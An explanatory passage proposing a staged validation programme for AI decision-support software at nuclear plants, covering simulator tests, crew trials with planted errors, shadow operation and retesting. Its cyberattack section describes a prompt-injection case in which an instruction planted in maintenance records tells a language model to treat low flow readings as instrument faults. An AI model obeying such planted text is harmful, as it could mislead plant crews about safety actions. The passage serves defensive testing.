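Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told 404 Media that the slides amounted to a concerted effort to remove people from the loop. She objected in particular to combining the 5 percent aim with AI-written safety analyses. She called this unheard of in other safety-critical fields, which usually emphasize meaningful human control. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who attended the talk, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade into serious accidents, or that people could lose the know-how and safety culture they need to act as required.

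Khlaaf overstates the case when she speaks of eliminating human intervention, since the slide allowed for some. Her objection is also weaker for a self-reliant plant, where safety doesn't depend on anyone acting in time. But her point about the combination is strong, because an error in an AI-written analysis could get past both the people who approve the plant and the software that runs it.

Guerra's concern about know-how is the hardest to answer with better software. The more reliable the software is, the less practice the crew gets. An operator who works 2,000 hours a year and intervenes for 5 percent of them has 100 hours of practice, nearly all on routine tasks. Simulator training can make up some of the difference, but its cost uses up part of the saving.

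### Integrated system validation

Regulators already have a way of testing people and equipment together, called integrated system validation. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use *NUREG-0711, Rev. 3* to review how applicants take human abilities into account in a design. The review has twelve elements, including function allocation, staffing, procedures and training. Integrated system validation is part of the verification and validation element and takes place late, when the design is nearly complete. Crews work through scenarios on a full-scope simulator or a similarly realistic replica, and testers judge whether the system as a whole supports safe operation.

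The scenarios should sample normal operation, equipment failures and accidents, as well as conditions that make the work harder, such as a high workload or a failed display. The NRC's guidance warns against choosing only scenarios that are easy to run, follow the textbook or will almost certainly go well. The test crews should resemble those who will run the plant, so neither the system's designers nor operators chosen for their skill should take part.

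Testers set the pass criteria beforehand. For example, the crew might have to stop the coolant pumps before the deadline in the plant's accident analysis. Measures of workload and situation awareness mainly help explain the results. If a crew misses a pass criterion, good results from other crews do not cancel the failure. The testers record a discrepancy, look for its cause and check the correction before they treat the design as valid. Smaller projects may skip some of these steps, because other guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets reviewers screen out some human factors activities.

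This approach suits decision software better than a written examination does, but it assumes a fixed design. Software that keeps learning may have changed by the time the plant starts. Software whose answers vary also makes it harder to compare crews. If one crew receives good advice and another receives bad advice in the same scenario, the difference in their results is weak evidence about the crews. Testers therefore need to record exactly what each crew saw and replay some of the same advice to other crews.

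Rare errors may never appear during validation. If crews receive 100 separate recommendations and the software is wrong 1 percent of the time, there is a 37 percent chance that every recommendation will be right. The testers would then learn nothing about how crews respond to a wrong recommendation.

### A staged programme

This test programme is a proposal, not a regulatory requirement, though parts of it come from existing practice. Before testing starts, the developer should state which decisions the software will support, freeze the software version and write down what counts as a failure.

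| Stage | Question | Main measures | Stop if | Go on if | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Does the software know this plant's rules? | Correct answers in each subject; consistency across wordings | It misstates a safety limit | It passes every subject on unpublished questions | Adapted from operator examinations |
| Replay of plant records | Can it use real measurements? | Time to a correct diagnosis; false warnings | It misses serious events, or false warnings bury them | It recognizes unseen events early enough to act | Proposal |
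| Closed-loop simulation | Does its advice work on new faults? | Limit violations, regret, time margin, abstention | It recommends breaking a safety limit | It completes the planned tests and beats simple rules | Statistical testing is established; hidden fault types are a proposal |
| Crew trials | Do crews decide better with it, and what happens when it is wrong? | Wrong advice accepted; right advice rejected; plant performance | Wrong advice leads to a broken safety limit | Crews benefit, and other equipment contains the errors they miss | NUREG-0711 for crews and criteria; planted errors are a proposal |
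| Shadow operation | Does it still work on live data? | Missed events, false warnings, calibration, time out of service | Its performance falls below the agreed range | It stays within that range for a full fuel cycle | Proposal |
| Limited advisory use | Does it help in practice? | Accepted errors; decisions with and without advice | An accepted error threatens a safety limit, or crews cannot work without it | Independent reviewers approve each extension | Proposal |

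Stopping means withdrawing that version, repairing it and returning to the earliest stage that the repair could affect. The developers should not be the ones to decide this, because they will usually have a schedule to meet.

### Tests before a crew sees the advice

Knowledge tests should include pairs of questions that differ in one decisive fact. In the Salem case, a tester could keep the three flow readings the same and change the power from 25 to 60 percent, which would change the correct answer from a manual trip to an automatic one. Software that has only learned to associate low flow with a trip would get one of the two wrong. Testers should also ask questions that the plant's documents cannot answer, to see whether the software declines to answer.

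Replay uses measurements that the plant recorded during past events. The software receives them in their original order and at their original speed, without the later readings that show how the event ended. A language model may have been trained on a public report of the event, so the best test cases are events that are unpublished or that happened after the model's training ended. Replaying months of ordinary operation is just as useful, because it reveals false warnings. If a plant has two real faults a year and the software gives one false warning a day, only about one warning in 180 is real, and the crew will soon stop paying attention.

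Replaying a recording can test the software's diagnosis only up to the first important action, because the recorded measurements do not change in response to the software's advice. If the crew reduced power and the software would have continued at full power, the later measurements reflect the crew's decision. Testing beyond that point requires a simulator.

For the simulator stage, an independent team should choose the faults and keep whole categories secret from the developers. If the developers trained the software on pump failures, the hidden set might contain leaks, blocked valves and maintenance mistakes. Once the developers have seen the results and adjusted the software, the team needs a new set of faults. The tests should also include a short list of fixed rules for comparison, because a neural network that does no better than the rules only makes the plant harder to analyse.

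### Crew trials with planted errors

Testers should run each event with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice, using a different licensed crew each time. The crews should know, as they would at a plant, that the software can be wrong, but not when it will be. Wrong recommendations should be rare, and testers can take them from the errors the software made in earlier stages.

To show that crews catch 99 percent of errors, a trial would need about 300 planted errors with none missed. A trial in which errors are rare can't realistically include that many. The programme should therefore continue only if the protection system or another independent safeguard can contain the errors that crews miss. If no safeguard covers a type of advice, such as when to stop the coolant pumps during a leak, the software should not give it.

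The trials should also test handover. Testers could remove the software halfway through a procedure and ask the crew to name the current step, describe the plant's condition and continue. They should record how long this takes and compare it with the time available under those plant conditions. The crews should have several months' experience of the software in training, because new users still remember how to work without it and may make the results look too good.

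A blank screen is easier to deal with than frozen software, because everyone can see that the system has failed. Frozen software may leave its last recommendation on display while the plant changes, so a crew could follow advice based on a pressure reading that is ten minutes out of date. Testers should stage both kinds of failure. The display should show the age of its data and remove expired advice.

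### Cyberattack

An attacker may be able to influence a crew without access to the plant's controls. If a language model searches maintenance records, the attacker could plant an instruction there to treat every low flow reading as an instrument fault. A one-way data link would prevent the software from sending commands to the plant, but false text or measurements could still reach the software.

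An independent team should test the software with altered documents, falsified readings and a tampered update, first in the simulator and then with crews, but not on live plant equipment. The main measures are whether the advice changes and how long it takes someone to notice. The software fails if an outsider can change its advice about a safety action without any warning to the crew. A digital signature helps with updates by confirming who made the file, but a genuine update can still contain a mistake.

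### From shadow operation to limited use

Shadow operation exposes the software to worn sensors, maintenance work and the plant's changing condition. It should last for at least one full fuel cycle, usually 18 to 24 months at a US plant. By the end of a cycle, a pressurized water reactor has much less boron in its coolant, so warming the coolant reduces reactivity more strongly than it did at the beginning. Six months of good results early in the cycle would not show that the software handles this difference.

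Someone also has to decide in advance what to do if the software appears to find a real danger. Withholding the warning from the crew would be hard to defend, but passing it on would end the shadow test for that event. A reasonable compromise is for an engineer outside the control room to review urgent warnings and report any confirmed problem through the plant's normal channels. The evaluators should then record that event separately, because the software has influenced the outcome.

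The first advisory use should be narrow and leave operators plenty of time, for example early warnings about feedwater pumps at steady power. Operators would enter their own diagnosis before seeing the software's. This takes longer, so it would not suit an emergency, but it keeps operators in practice and shows how they decide without help. It would also give some evidence on Guerra's concern. If their unaided diagnoses get worse over a year, operators are losing skills they may need when the software fails.

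Permission for this use should expire after a fixed period unless reviewers renew it. Each new task should require separate approval, since a good record with feedwater pumps is weak evidence that the software will handle leaks well. Giving the software authority to act, even with a human veto, would need its own test programme.

### Retesting after updates

A new version of the software can be more accurate on average and still be worse in cases that matter. Suppose the old version is right in 960 of 1,000 simulated events and the new one in 970. The new version might have corrected 35 errors and introduced 25 others. Testers should run both versions on the same events and examine each of the 25 new errors, because operators may have learned to trust the software in those situations.

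How much to repeat depends on what changed. The following scheme is also a proposal.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| The digital twin recalibrates within limits that reviewers approved beforehand | Comparison with new plant measurements |
| The plant revises a procedure | Knowledge tests on that procedure and simulations that use it |
| The display or the wording of advice changes | Crew trials, including planted errors |
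| The developer retrains or replaces the model | Every stage, including shadow operation |

The first row has a precedent in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration can approve certain future changes to an AI device in advance. At a reactor, the approved range would have to be narrow enough for engineers to have tested its extremes. Otherwise, data from a drifting sensor could gradually alter the twin until it classified a failing pump as normal.

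A shortened retest can find new errors, but it does not restore the old reliability figure, so the owner must either repeat the statistical tests or make a weaker claim. This is a good reason to group updates and to run the model on the plant's own computers, where a vendor cannot replace it without notice. The plant should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall. It would need to tell crews when it switches back, since the older software makes different mistakes.
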